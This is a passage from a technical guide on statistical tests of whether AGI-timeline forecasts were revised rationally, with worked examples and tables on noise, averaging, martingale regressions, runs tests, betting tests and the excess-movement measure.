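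Inferring probabilities makes the series longer and keeps in some forecasters who would otherwise be left out, but the tester's assumptions can create revisions that the forecaster didn't make. Fitting the same type of curve to every forecast reduces this problem, because much of the error will be the same each time and will cancel out when the tester subtracts one forecast from the next. If the tester instead picks whichever curve looks best each time, some of the revisions will come from the change of curve. If the tester marks each number as stated or inferred in a separate column, they can repeat the analysis with only the stated ones. A result that disappears in this smaller set may have come from the curves, but real effects are also harder to find with less data.

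### How noise imitates overreaction

Suppose a forecaster's probability stays at 30% for three months, but the tester misreads a chart and records 33% for the second month. The series now shows a 3-point rise followed by a 3-point fall. Every such error creates two false revisions in opposite directions, which is also the pattern that overreaction would produce.

To see how large the effect is, write each recorded forecast as the true forecast plus an error e(t), and suppose that the errors are independent of each other and of the true forecasts. Then

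recorded revision at t = true revision + e(t) − e(t−1)

recorded revision at t+1 = next true revision + e(t+1) − e(t)

The error e(t) enters one revision with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. If the errors have variance σ² and the true revisions have variance s² and no correlation, the covariance of neighbouring revisions is −σ² and the variance of each is s² + 2σ². So

correlation = −σ² / (s² + 2σ²)

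When the noise variance equals the variance of the true revisions, the correlation is −1/3. As the noise grows, it approaches −1/2.

Rounding has nearly the same effect. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest ten points, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If their true revisions are also about that size, neighbouring revisions will have a correlation close to −0.3. It isn't quite −1/3 because successive rounding errors are not fully independent. A rounded series is easy to recognise because the same few figures recur.

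Noise also affects tests that compare revisions with the level of the forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) introduced such a test for language models. It fits a line predicting the change in a belief from the belief held beforehand, and for a rational agent the slope should be zero. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, used this test on five language models that were choosing batches of chemical and biological experiments. Another model read their reasoning and estimated what they believed, so the recorded beliefs were noisy. Akke and colleagues worked out that the fitted slope will then tend towards

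slope = [Cov(true revision, true belief) − σ²] / [Var(true belief) + σ²]

For a rational agent the covariance is zero, so the slope is −σ² / [Var(true belief) + σ²]. This is always negative, and a negative slope is supposed to indicate overreaction.

Akke and colleagues checked the formula on a simulated agent that updated its beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. In each of 300 runs, the program picked a hidden combination of components at random. The agent tried combinations and saw a noisy count of how many components matched. The researchers then added random errors to the agent's beliefs, matching the amount of noise they had estimated in the real data. The formula predicted a slope of −0.040. The fitted slope was −0.035 (95% confidence interval −0.041 to −0.030), so the test classed a perfectly rational agent as overreacting.

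Their repair uses the reading from one period earlier. Where b(t) is the recorded belief, the corrected slope is

Cov(b(t+1) − b(t), b(t−1)) / Cov(b(t), b(t−1))

The error in b(t−1) is not in either reading used to calculate the revision, so it no longer creates a false connection. With this correction, the simulated agent's slope was 0.002, and the confidence interval included zero. The real language models still appeared to overreact.

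The simulation confirms the algebra, but only under the repair's assumption that errors are independent from one reading to the next. A tester who misreads the same chart in the same direction every month would violate that assumption.

Noise distorts autocorrelation more than it distorts this slope. Suppose the noise and the true revisions each have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the forecasts have one of 20 points. The slope is then only −0.04, but the correlation between neighbouring revisions is −1/3. A similar remedy works for autocorrelation, which is to compare each revision with the one two periods earlier, since the two share no reading.

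Some noise is the forecaster's own error, as when a person's stated probability moves from 30% to 40% and back for no reason. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it might be better to treat very large random errors as a departure from rationality than as noise to remove. That seems fair when the forecaster entered the numbers, but not when the tester read them off a graph.

### How averages and old forecasts imitate underreaction

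Monthly averages can reduce noise, but they also create a positive correlation between successive changes. Suppose a forecast stands at 30% until the middle of June, then jumps to 42% and stays there. The monthly averages for May, June and July are 30%, 36% and 42%, so one jump becomes two rises in a row. *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain* (Working, 1960) shows that if the original series is a random walk, meaning that its changes are independent of each other, the correlation between neighbouring changes in its averages approaches +0.25 as the number of observations in each average grows. With two observations per average, the correlation is about 0.17.

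The economist James Stock (1987) uses exchange rates to explain the effect in *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics*. The changes in the monthly average from May to June and from June to July both contain June's daily movements. Stock warns that a test of the monthly averages may therefore wrongly reject a random walk.

This mistake is easy to make, even for specialists. *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation* (Crawley, 2019) found that recent research on household income and spending had overlooked Working's result. Correcting one prominent study raised its estimate of the effect of temporary income changes on spending from 0.05 to 0.24.

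Taking the forecast at the same point in every period, such as the last day of the month, avoids this problem. A San José State University page about interval averages gives the same advice. *Temporal aggregation of random walk processes and implications for economic analysis* (Ahmad and Paya, 2020) gives exact formulas for the correlation to expect when testers only have averages.

Old forecasts cause a larger and longer-lasting error. A website's community forecast may include members who haven't visited for months, and even a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus' does, may take time to catch up. Let x(t) be the forecast that every member would give if they updated today. Suppose that x(t) is a martingale, and that the aggregate A(t) closes a fraction k of the gap each period:

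A(t) = A(t−1) + k[x(t) − A(t−1)]

The aggregate's revision is R(t) = k[x(t) − A(t−1)]. After it, a fraction 1 − k of the gap remains. Next period's gap is that remainder plus whatever change the new news makes to x, so

R(t+1) = (1 − k)R(t) + k[x(t+1) − x(t)]

The new change in x does not correlate with anything that came before, so once the process has settled down, the correlation between neighbouring revisions is 1 − k. If the aggregate closes half the gap each period, the correlation is 0.5, and news that moves every up-to-date forecaster by 16 points will move the aggregate by 8, then 4, then 2, then 1.

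In this case the aggregate's revisions are predictable, and anyone who quotes it as the best current estimate should know that. But each member's forecast was rational when they made it, so the pattern is not evidence that the members reacted too little. A tester can check whether they did by rebuilding the aggregate from forecasts made within each period, preferably by the same people, because changes in membership also move the aggregate. In an example on the Metaculus site, the community forecast falls from 70% to 50% in four days only because one person joins and another withdraws.

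Comparing revisions two periods apart helps to tell these errors apart:

| Source of the error | Correlation, neighbouring revisions | Correlation, two periods apart | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise as large as the true revisions | −0.33 | 0 | Overreaction |
| Averages within each period | about +0.25 | 0 | Underreaction |
| Old forecasts, half the gap closed per period | +0.50 | +0.25 | Underreaction |

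Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. A noisy series built from monthly averages may show no correlation, even though the noise and the averaging are both serious problems.

### Choose the window and the test before looking at the trend

People want to test AGI forecasts because the forecasts began to shorten around 2020. A test window that starts in 2020 is therefore certain to contain the trend that prompted the test. Suppose a rational forecaster's monthly revisions are equally likely to be up or down. The chance that they go up in six particular months chosen in advance is 1 in 64, but the chance of six rises in a row somewhere in a five-year record is about 37%. A tester who notices such a run, starts the window at its first month and reports odds of 1 in 64 greatly overstates the evidence.

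A tester should include every forecast back to the first one that uses the same definition, because evidence for predictable drift is weak if it depends on leaving out years when the forecast barely moved. The Metaculus question on the first general AI system dates from 2020, so its record cannot start any earlier. Selection can still bias the test, since the tester probably chose this question over others because its forecast had moved so far.

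The choice of test creates the same problem. Three target dates, two spacings and two starting points already give twelve versions of one analysis, and the most striking version will look more significant than it is.

One remedy is pre-registration, which means publishing a complete, dated plan before seeing the data. The plan should name the event, the statistic, the spacing, the window, the test, and the result that would count as evidence of drift. This helps only in part with existing forecasts. A plan written in 2026 prevents the tester from trying twelve versions of the test on the 2020–2025 record and reporting only the best, but the tester already knows which way the forecasts moved. Only forecasts made after the plan can give a clean test, and those take years to accumulate. In the meantime, a tester can look for a specific pattern in the old record, such as positive correlation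 between monthly revisions, and check whether it continues as new data arrive.

### Checklist

1. Save the exact definition with every forecast, and drop any revision that spans a change of wording.
2. Use the probability of AGI by a fixed date, and subtract the no-news value before calculating revisions.
3. Record when each forecast was made, take values at the same point in each period, and leave gaps empty.
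4. Mark inferred numbers and repeat the test without them.
5. Check for rounding, averages, old forecasts and changes of membership, and compare revisions two periods apart.
6. Publish the window and the test first, and keep later forecasts for the final check.

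## Testing whether revisions could have been foreseen

Nobody can yet score an AGI forecast against the actual arrival date, but a tester can compare each forecast with the forecaster's previous one. If the forecaster is rational, revisions measured from the no-news value should average zero, and nothing the forecaster already knew should predict them. Tests of this range from taking a simple average to comparing whole distributions, but a rational forecaster can fail any of them.

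### An invented record

Suppose that every quarter for three years, a forecaster publishes a probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2040, starting at 30%. They always think there is a 0.5% chance that AGI will arrive in the coming quarter, and it never does. The no-news value for the first quarter is (30 − 0.5) / (100 − 0.5), or 29.6%. They publish 31.6%, so their first revision is +2 points.

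| Quarter | No-news value | New forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 31.6% | +2 |
| 2 | 31.3% | 34.3% | +3 |
| 3 | 34.0% | 35.0% | +1 |
| 4 | 34.6% | 33.6% | −1 |
| 5 | 33.3% | 31.3% | −2 |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.0% | +1 |
| 7 | 31.6% | 35.6% | +4 |
| 8 | 35.3% | 38.3% | +3 |
| 9 | 38.0% | 40.0% | +2 |
| 10 | 39.7% | 38.7% | −1 |
| 11 | 38.4% | 39.4% | +1 |
| 12 | 39.1% | 38.1% | −1 |

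The forecast rises by about 8 points, but the revisions add up to 12, because the passage of time alone would have lowered it by about 4.

### The average revision

The simplest hypothesis is that the revisions have a mean of zero. With n revisions, the tester calculates

t = average revision / (standard deviation of the revisions / √n)

The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average would be from zero by chance. Testers usually treat a t above 2 or below -2 as unusual. In the invented record, the average is 1 point, the standard deviation is 1.9 and the standard error is 0.55, so t is 1.8. If revisions follow a bell curve, a rational forecaster would get an average at least this far from zero about one time in ten. A tester who forgot the no-news path would find an average of 0.67 points and a t of 1.2.

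This test needs two numbers per quarter, the probability for the fixed date and the probability for the coming quarter. Its weakness is that it estimates how large revisions can be from only those that happened. The forecaster described earlier, who each month either raised the probability by 2 points or, less often, cut it by 10, had a 16% chance of making ten increases in a row. Every revision would then be +2, so the standard deviation would be zero, t would be infinite, and the test would wrongly reject a rational forecaster whose luck was only mildly unusual.

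### Runs in one direction

People who complain about AGI forecasts often point to a long series of moves the same way. A runs test checks whether rises and falls are more bunched together than they would be in a random order. A run is an unbroken stretch of revisions with the same sign. With U rises and D falls in random order, where n = U + D,

expected runs = 1 + 2UD / n

variance = 2UD(2UD − n) / (n²(n − 1))

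The invented record has six runs. With eight rises and four falls in random order, the tester should expect 6.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A random order would often produce a streak like the rises in quarters 6 to 9, even though they look striking on a chart.

A runs test needs only the direction of each revision, so it is useful when a tester doesn't trust the exact figures. But the martingale rule limits only the average revision. The chance of a rise can change from one quarter to the next, so rises and falls don't have to come in random order.

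For example, suppose that for three years a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance each quarter that a government will ban large training runs. A ban would lower their forecast by 9 points, and each quarter without one raises it by 1 point. For the next three years, they think there is a 10% chance each quarter of a breakthrough, which would raise the forecast by 9 points, and each quarter without one lowers it by 1 point. The expected revision is zero every quarter. There is about an 8% chance that neither event happens, in which case the forecast rises 12 times and then falls 12 times. A runs test would put the chance of so few runs at less than one in a million.

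### Regressing revisions on earlier revisions

The best-known test comes from economics. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, William Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. Testers can rarely list all that information, so Nordhaus tested a weaker requirement, weak efficiency, which considers only the forecaster's own past forecasts. If a forecast is weakly efficient, each revision and the final error should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions, though nobody can check the final error for AGI forecasts yet.

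The tester fits a line through pairs of neighbouring revisions:

r(t) = a + b × r(t−1) + error

Under weak efficiency, both a and b are zero. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative b means that they tend to reverse. The twelve invented revisions give eleven pairs, and the fitted line is

r(t) = 0.44 + 0.40 × r(t−1)

None of the three tests establishes that this forecaster was updating too slowly, though the chart alone might make someone confident of it. The estimate of b suggests that each point of revision in one quarter predicts another 0.4 points in the next. That would be a serious fault, but the standard error is 0.32, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

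Nordhaus's own results were much clearer. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts. If the tests were independent and each sign equally likely, such an uneven split would essentially never happen. The tests were probably not independent, since the same shocks move many economic forecasts, but the result is still hard to attribute to chance. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had found something similar in about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. News entered the forecasts slowly, as it would if forecasters disliked making large, sudden changes.

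Not every group of professionals shows this so clearly. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied fund managers' predictions of UK inflation for seven target dates, typically with 23 monthly forecasts for each. The forecasts were biased upwards, but the evidence of inefficiency was much less clear. A tester therefore has some reason to suspect slow updating in AGI forecasts before looking at them, but not enough to assume it.

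The regression needs evenly spaced forecasts of the same event, and it is affected by the data problems described in the previous section. Noise makes b too low, while averages and old forecasts make it too high. Uneven movement can also make revisions to rational forecasts look predictable. Foster and Stine simulated 250 series of perfectly rational forecasts in which most of the movement came shortly before the target date. When they fitted ordinary regressions of each change on the four before it, past changes falsely appeared to predict later ones, because a few large changes near the end dominated each fit. AGI forecasts could have the same problem if they barely move for years and then jump when a new model comes out. Standard errors that allow for uneven variance reduce the problem, but they are unreliable with only a couple of dozen revisions.

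A forecaster can also pass this test while ignoring most of the evidence. Someone who follows only chip prices, and responds to them correctly, will have uncorrelated revisions. To catch this, the tester can add to the regression other information that was available to the forecaster, such as the previous year's benchmark gains. If last year's gains predict this year's revision, the forecaster failed to use them when they were published. This version of the test comes closest to the charge against the forecasters of 2020, but it also gives the tester many more variables to try.

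### Regressing revisions on the forecast itself

The previous section mentioned a test that predicts each revision from the forecast before it:

b(t+1) − b(t) = β₀ + β₁ × b(t) + error

The slope β₁ is the martingale score. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs to fall further, which *Martingale Score* calls belief entrenchment. If it is negative, beliefs drift back towards the middle.

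He et al. proposed the score and tested it on six language models, using questions from forecasting sites, a debating forum and academic peer review. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had a positive score. The average on forecasting questions was 0.037 per step, so a belief starting at 80% gained about 1.5 points per step relative to one starting at 40%. Higher scores were also associated with less accurate forecasts, which is some evidence that the score measures a real fault. Independent noise in the estimated beliefs would have pushed the scores below zero, so it can't explain the positive ones.

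He and colleagues had more than 100 questions for each combination. Testing one forecaster's AGI record is much harder, because the fitted slope is biased even when the data contain no noise. In the regression, a forecast counts as high or low relative to the average of the whole record, which the forecaster could not have known at the time. Since a forecast must either fall from its highest point or end there, high values will seem to predict falls. For a random walk with 24 steps, the fitted slope averages about −0.2, although the true slope is zero. A slope is unusual only if it is at least about three standard errors below zero, rather than two.

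Using many forecasters instead of many quarters avoids that bias but introduces another. Suppose two rational forecasters give AGI by 2040 probabilities of 10% and 50%, and they see a result that is twice as likely if AGI is coming by then. The first moves to 18% and the second to 67%. A line through their revisions, plotted against their starting probabilities, has a slope of 0.21, which looks like severe entrenchment even though both applied Bayes' theorem correctly. The slope should average out only over many pieces of good and bad news.

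The score also misses the kind of drift that people suspect in AGI forecasts. If every forecaster's belief predictably rises by 5 points, whatever its starting level, β₁ is zero and the drift appears in β₀. A tester should therefore check both coefficients.

### Testing the whole distribution

A forecaster could move probability from the 2030s to the late 2020s without changing their probability of AGI by 2040, and a test based on 2040 alone would miss the shift. Foster and Stine's threshold martingales, which are probabilities for fixed thresholds, let a tester follow several dates at once. If the revisions could not have been foreseen, regressing each probability's changes on its own earlier values should give coefficients that are all zero.

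They also suggest setting each forecaster's threshold at a chosen percentile of their first forecast. If one forecaster's first median is 2035 and another's is 2060, the tester can track the probability of AGI by 2035 for one and by 2060 for the other. Both series then start at 50%, which makes them easier to combine.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, test every date together. They use the fact that today's distribution should be the average of the distributions the forecaster might publish next. Suppose we draw a date at random from the next forecast. Before seeing that forecast, we should expect the draw to follow today's distribution, so it should be equally likely to land at any percentile of it. The test works as follows:

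1. Take two neighbouring forecasts and draw a random arrival date from the newer one.
2. Find the percentile of that date in the older forecast. If the older forecast gave a 37% chance of AGI by then, record 0.37.
3. Repeat this for every neighbouring pair, with a fresh draw each time.
4. Check whether the recorded numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other, using a standard test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov for the spread.

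The test can use revisions alone because the random date stands in for the real arrival date. For AGI, the tester should first replace the older forecast with its no-news version, because the newer forecast already takes into account that AGI did not arrive between the two.

For example, the quartiles of the 2025 Metaculus reading were November 2027, July 2032 and December 2041. Suppose the next forecast, after the no-news adjustment, gives a 28%, 55% and 79% chance of AGI by those dates. It then puts 28% of its probability in the first quarter of the old distribution, 27% in the second, 24% in the third and 21% in the last. One such revision does not show a predictable pattern. Over many revisions, the probability in each quarter should average 25%, and if the first stays near 28%, the forecaster is predictably moving towards earlier dates.

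This test can find faults that Nordhaus's cannot. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster believes that each future shock has twice its true standard deviation. The mean of each forecast is correct, so the revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. But the forecasts are too wide, so the percentiles bunch around the middle. In another, the forecaster moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the best available one. Each percentile then depends on the direction of earlier revisions, so the percentiles are not independent.

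The test can still miss some faults. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts in which each neighbouring pair passes but the first and last fail when compared directly, so the test is worth repeating with some forecasts left out. They also stress that the test mainly checks whether a sequence is consistent with itself. If someone attached a rational sequence of forecasts to an unrelated event, every number calculated from the revisions would stay the same.

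For AGI, though, the larger problem is the random draw. Suppose a forecaster's probability rises by an average of 2 percentage points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 2 points. After 24 quarters, the average revision is likely to be almost five standard errors from zero. But a date drawn from each new forecast might fall before the old median 52% of the time instead of 50%, and it would take about 2,500 quarters to distinguish those two rates at two standard errors. The random-draw test can examine the entire forecast, but it is very weak when each revision is small.

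### What 24 quarters can reveal

Six years of quarterly forecasts give 24 revisions. If these have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their mean is s/√24, or 0.20s. The average revision must therefore exceed about 0.41s to differ from zero by two standard errors. If s is 3 percentage points, that is 1.2 points a quarter, or 29 points over the six years. A forecast could rise from 30% to 58% with an average revision just below this threshold.

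Even this is optimistic, because chance can also hide a real drift. If the true drift is exactly 0.41s, the tester will detect it only about half the time. The true drift must be about 0.58s for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The standard error of an autocorrelation near zero is about 1/√n, so with 24 revisions the estimate must again exceed about 0.4. The test would detect a website whose aggregate closes only half the gap to its members' current views each quarter, which produces a correlation of 0.5, but it would often miss milder faults. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 100 quarters, or 25 years. Short records also tend to understate positive autocorrelation.

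Monthly forecasts would not help in testing the average revision. Splitting each quarter into three gives three times as many revisions, but the drift in each is a third as large, and the two effects cancel. Only a longer record helps with this test. Monthly data do help in testing for autocorrelation, because 72 revisions lower the cutoff to about 0.24, but shorter intervals also make stale forecasts and rounding a bigger problem.

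Economists can pool revisions across target events when each has only a few forecasts, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposed. Each year's inflation is a separate target, but AGI is a single event. A tester could add forecasts of other AI milestones, though the same news will change many of those forecasts too.

### Ten forecasters, one set of news

Adding forecasters provides less independent data than the number of revisions suggests, because forecasters react to the same news. If two impressive new models each lead ten people to raise their forecasts, the twenty resulting revisions reflect only two surprises.

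Suppose that m forecasters have equally variable revisions, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ in the same quarter. Their average revision is as informative as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.7, the effective number of independent forecasters is 1.4. The smallest detectable drift falls only from 0.41 to 0.35 standard deviations, whereas ten independent forecasters would lower it to 0.13. A thousand forecasters would barely improve on ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43 here.

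An ordinary regression on all 240 revisions will give standard errors that are much too small. It is safer to average the forecasters within each quarter and test the 24 averages, or to cluster the standard errors by quarter. The same caution applies to the 1,200 adjustments that Nordhaus and Durlauf examined, because four forecasters were following the same economy for five years.

### Predicting later revisions

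A regression on a short record will always fit some pattern. If a tester has 24 quarterly revisions and uses the previous four to predict each of the last 20, the regression will explain about 21% of the variance on average, even if the revisions are random.

Foster and Stine avoid this by predicting each change with an equation fitted only to earlier changes. They then compare the squared errors with those from always predicting no change:

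score = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared changes)

A positive score means that the equation predicted better than assuming "no change". In their simulations of rational forecasts, more than 90% of the scores were negative, so the patterns that had looked significant in the ordinary regressions usually predicted worse than assuming no change.

The tester can still choose among equations, however. If they try 20 on an old record, and each independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. If they then apply the best equation unchanged to later forecasts, the chance of a false alarm returns to 5%.

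In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) turns this into a betting game. At each step, the forecaster announces probabilities and must buy or sell tickets at those probabilities as prices. A sceptic chooses which tickets to hold before seeing the next forecast, then sells them at the new prices. The sceptic starts with one unit of money and may never risk going into debt. If the sceptic becomes rich, this counts against the forecaster.

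Vovk also proves that no sequence of forecasts is strictly contradictory, because any sequence could have come from a rational forecaster who kept learning things from outside the game. The sceptic can therefore only show that a rational forecaster would have been unlikely to make those forecasts. The limit on how far a rational forecast can grow also applies to the sceptic's money, so if the forecaster is rational, the chance of the sceptic ever multiplying it by x is at most 1/x. This bound holds even when revisions are skewed or uneven, so the test avoids the assumptions that weaken the average and the regressions.

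Suppose a sceptic bets on the invented record, always predicting that the next revision will have the same sign as the last. Each quarter they stake all their money on tickets for or against AGI by 2040, bought at the no-news price, and the bet is called off if AGI arrives that quarter. By the end, one dollar has become $1.34. Against a rational forecaster, the sceptic could have up to a 75% chance of doing this well, so the profit is hardly evidence that the revisions could have been foreseen, especially since the betting rule was chosen after the record was written.

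Betting that AGI forecasts will rise doesn't produce very strong evidence that the revisions were predictable. If a forecaster moves from 24% to 80% for AGI by 2040, a sceptic who bought at 24% has multiplied their money by 3.3, but the chance of such a gain can be as high as 30% even when the forecaster is rational. To get stronger evidence, the sceptic would have to predict the timing or size of the revisions, or bet on AGI by an earlier year that started with a lower probability.

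The straight-line extrapolation of the Metaculus AGI date was made in 2023, before the data it predicted, so it is a better test than any trend fitted afterwards. But one successful extrapolation is weak evidence, because it may be due in large part to a single unexpected advance. A failure would also be ambiguous, because forecasters who read that their revisions are predictable can correct the fault, and the pattern would then disappear from later data even if it was real in the earlier data.

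## Testing whether beliefs moved too much or too little

Rational forecasters change their minds because they learn something, which should on average make them more certain. Someone whose probability keeps swinging between 20% and 60% is changing their mind a lot without becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin developed a test that compares how far a forecaster's probability has moved with how far their uncertainty has fallen.

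They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares:

movement = sum of [p(t+1) − p(t)]²

uncertainty at t = p(t) × [1 − p(t)]

Uncertainty is 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Excess movement is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty, so it should average zero.

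For example, suppose you are forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. You start at 25%, where your uncertainty is 0.1875. Half the time the first toss is tails and you drop to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise you rise to 50% and then go to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, the same as your initial uncertainty. Similarly, a rational forecaster who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of 0.09 by the time they learn the answer, however many revisions they make.

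The changes must be squared because the sum of their absolute sizes has no similar limit. A forecast can move back and forth in tiny steps and cover any total distance.

### Why the two are equal

Write p for the present forecast and p′ for the next one. The excess movement from one revision is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

If we multiply this out, the squares of p′ cancel and it simplifies to

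(1 − 2p)(p′ − p)

The forecaster already knows p, so 1 − 2p is fixed. By the martingale rule, the expected value of p′ − p is zero, so the expected value of the product is also zero. This is true of every revision, and therefore of any series of revisions.

The simplified formula also shows that excess movement is the total profit of a sceptic who always bets on a move towards 50%. At each forecast p, the sceptic buys 1 − 2p tickets at price p, each worth a dollar if the event happens, and sells them at the next price. When p is above 50%, the number of tickets is negative, so the sceptic sells first and buys back later. The sceptic bets more when the forecaster is closer to certainty.

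The sceptic doesn't bet at exactly 50%, so this test misses some predictable revisions. For example, a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, though anyone could predict the move. The regression tests in the previous section miss different patterns, but they need evenly spaced forecasts. This test doesn't, so it suits people who publish AGI forecasts at irregular intervals.

### Two invented forecasts

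Suppose two people each publish, once a year, their probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both are sure it won't arrive while they are publishing.

| | Steady climb | Volatile path |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 20%, 40%, 30%, 50% |
| Movement | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Change in uncertainty | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Excess movement | 0.20 | 0.18 |

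The sceptic's bets give the same totals. On the steady climb they earn 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, for a total of 0.20. On the volatile path they earn 0.12, lose 0.02 and earn 0.08, for a total of 0.18.

The steady climb has the higher score, although it has less than half the movement and never reverses. Most of its score comes from the rise in uncertainty as the forecast moves from 10% to 50%. A high "excess movement" score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a forecast had too many swings.

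If a forecaster gives AGI some chance of arriving before their next forecast, the tester should replace p with the no-news value n, so each revision contributes (1 − 2n)(p′ − n).

### Why a climb from a low probability scores as excess

Any forecast that ends closer to 50% than it began has positive excess movement, because its uncertainty has risen and its movement can't be negative. When forecasters shorten their AGI timelines, the probability they give to AGI by an early date usually climbs from a low level. The forecast will fail this test for as long as that probability stays closer to 50% than where it started, even if every revision is perfectly rational.

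The possibility of a sharp drop can balance such a climb. Suppose the first forecaster expects governments either to ban the necessary research permanently or to leave it alone. Each year, a ban would take the forecast to 0%, and a year without one would raise it by 10 points. The chance of a ban is 1/2 in the first year, then 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the expected revision is zero each year.

| What happens | Chance | Excess movement |
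|---|---|---|
| Ban when the forecast is 10% | 50% | −0.08 |
| Ban when it is 20% | 16.7% | −0.04 |
| Ban when it is 30% | 8.3% | +0.02 |
| Ban when it is 40% | 5% | +0.10 |
| No ban, forecast reaches 50% | 20% | +0.20 |

The scores average zero when weighted by their probabilities. But a tester who looks only at the climb to 50% sees just the last row, which a rational forecaster had a one-in-five chance of producing.

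The score can fall only when the forecast moves away from 50%. If the steady climb continued in ten-point steps to 100%, the score would end at zero. If the forecast instead went back down to 10% in ten-point steps, the score would drop only to 0.08, because the forecaster has moved and is no more certain than at the start. Settling the question doesn't always lower the score. A forecast that goes straight from 50% to 0% or 100% keeps its score of 0.20, because the sceptic has no bet on that last move.

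The choice of target date can even reverse the result. Suppose that after one piece of news, a forecaster raises the probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 50%, and of AGI by 2100 from 60% to 90%. The first revision has excess movement of +0.32 and the second has −0.06, so the same change of mind looks like too much movement for one date and too little for the other. Augenblick and Rabin's version for several outcomes uses the whole forecast by adding up the excess movement for separate periods. With the periods before 2035, from 2035 to 2100, and after 2100 (or never), the total here is +0.26. This is less arbitrary than choosing one date, but the tester still has to choose the periods.

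### How many questions the test needs

In principle, a single path can move enough to count against a forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a forecast starts at 10%, a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time. Reaching 1.64 would take more than 160 ten-point moves. The steady climb has a movement of only 0.04.

There is no such limit on how little a forecast can move. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and a gaffe is equally unlikely on each of a great many days. A forecaster who starts at 50% will rise to 100% in tiny steps if the politician makes no gaffe. The total movement will then be almost zero, and the forecaster had a 50% chance of producing such a record. Little movement on a single question therefore can't, by itself, show that a forecaster was too stubborn.

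With many independent questions, a tester can check whether the average excess movement differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb, based on simulations, is that the total movement should be at least 3. Reaching that total takes about 34 questions if each starts at 10% and runs until it resolves. It would take 75 unresolved records like the steady climb, or nearly 600 like the twelve-quarter record in the previous section, whose movement was about 0.005.

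Even then, the test may miss moderate faults. In simulations of forecasters who gave new evidence 20% too much weight, it detected the fault 10% of the time with 10 questions, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. Regressing each revision on the previous one detected it only 14% of the time with 100 questions. A few very informative pieces of evidence can also cause false alarms. When each piece of evidence pointed the right way 95% of the time, the test wrongly rejected 35% of rational forecasters with 10 questions, but only 5% with 100.

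AGI forecasts can't supply anything like 100 independent questions, because different target dates and different forecasters all depend on the same news.

Recording errors always raise the expected score. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, they add an average of 2σ² of false excess per revision. A standard deviation of 3 percentage points would add about 0.022 over twelve revisions, four times the actual movement in the twelve-quarter record.

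### Which mistakes cause too much movement, and which too little

Augenblick and Rabin studied four mistakes. Overreaction and underreaction mean giving new evidence too much or too little weight. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to what you believed before, and their version of confirmation bias means giving it too much.

Suppose a forecaster correctly starts at 20%, then sees the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The result has a 32% chance of being positive. The biased forecasters in the table halve or double the weight of either the evidence or the earlier belief on the log-odds scale.

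| Forecaster | After a negative result | After a positive result | Average | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.9% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Overreacts | 1.5% | 80% | 26.6% | +0.040 |
| Neglects the base rate | 11.1% | 66.7% | 28.9% | +0.053 |
| Underreacts | 11.1% | 33.3% | 18.2% | −0.011 |
| Has confirmation bias | 1.5% | 20% | 7.4% | −0.075 |

Overreaction makes a forecast move too far in either direction, but a forecast of 20% has more room to rise than to fall, so the average moves up towards 50%. Underreaction moves the average down, away from 50%. The test can distinguish overreaction and base-rate neglect from underreaction and confirmation bias, but it can't distinguish the two mistakes within each pair.

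The averages include negative results. If the result is positive, even the person who underreacts has excess movement of +0.08, and the rational forecaster has +0.18. This matters for AGI because people who accuse forecasters of updating too slowly cite a rising forecast, and a single rise from a low probability gives almost any forecaster a positive score. Underreaction should produce a negative average only over many questions, including some where the forecast fell.

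### What the test found in real forecasts

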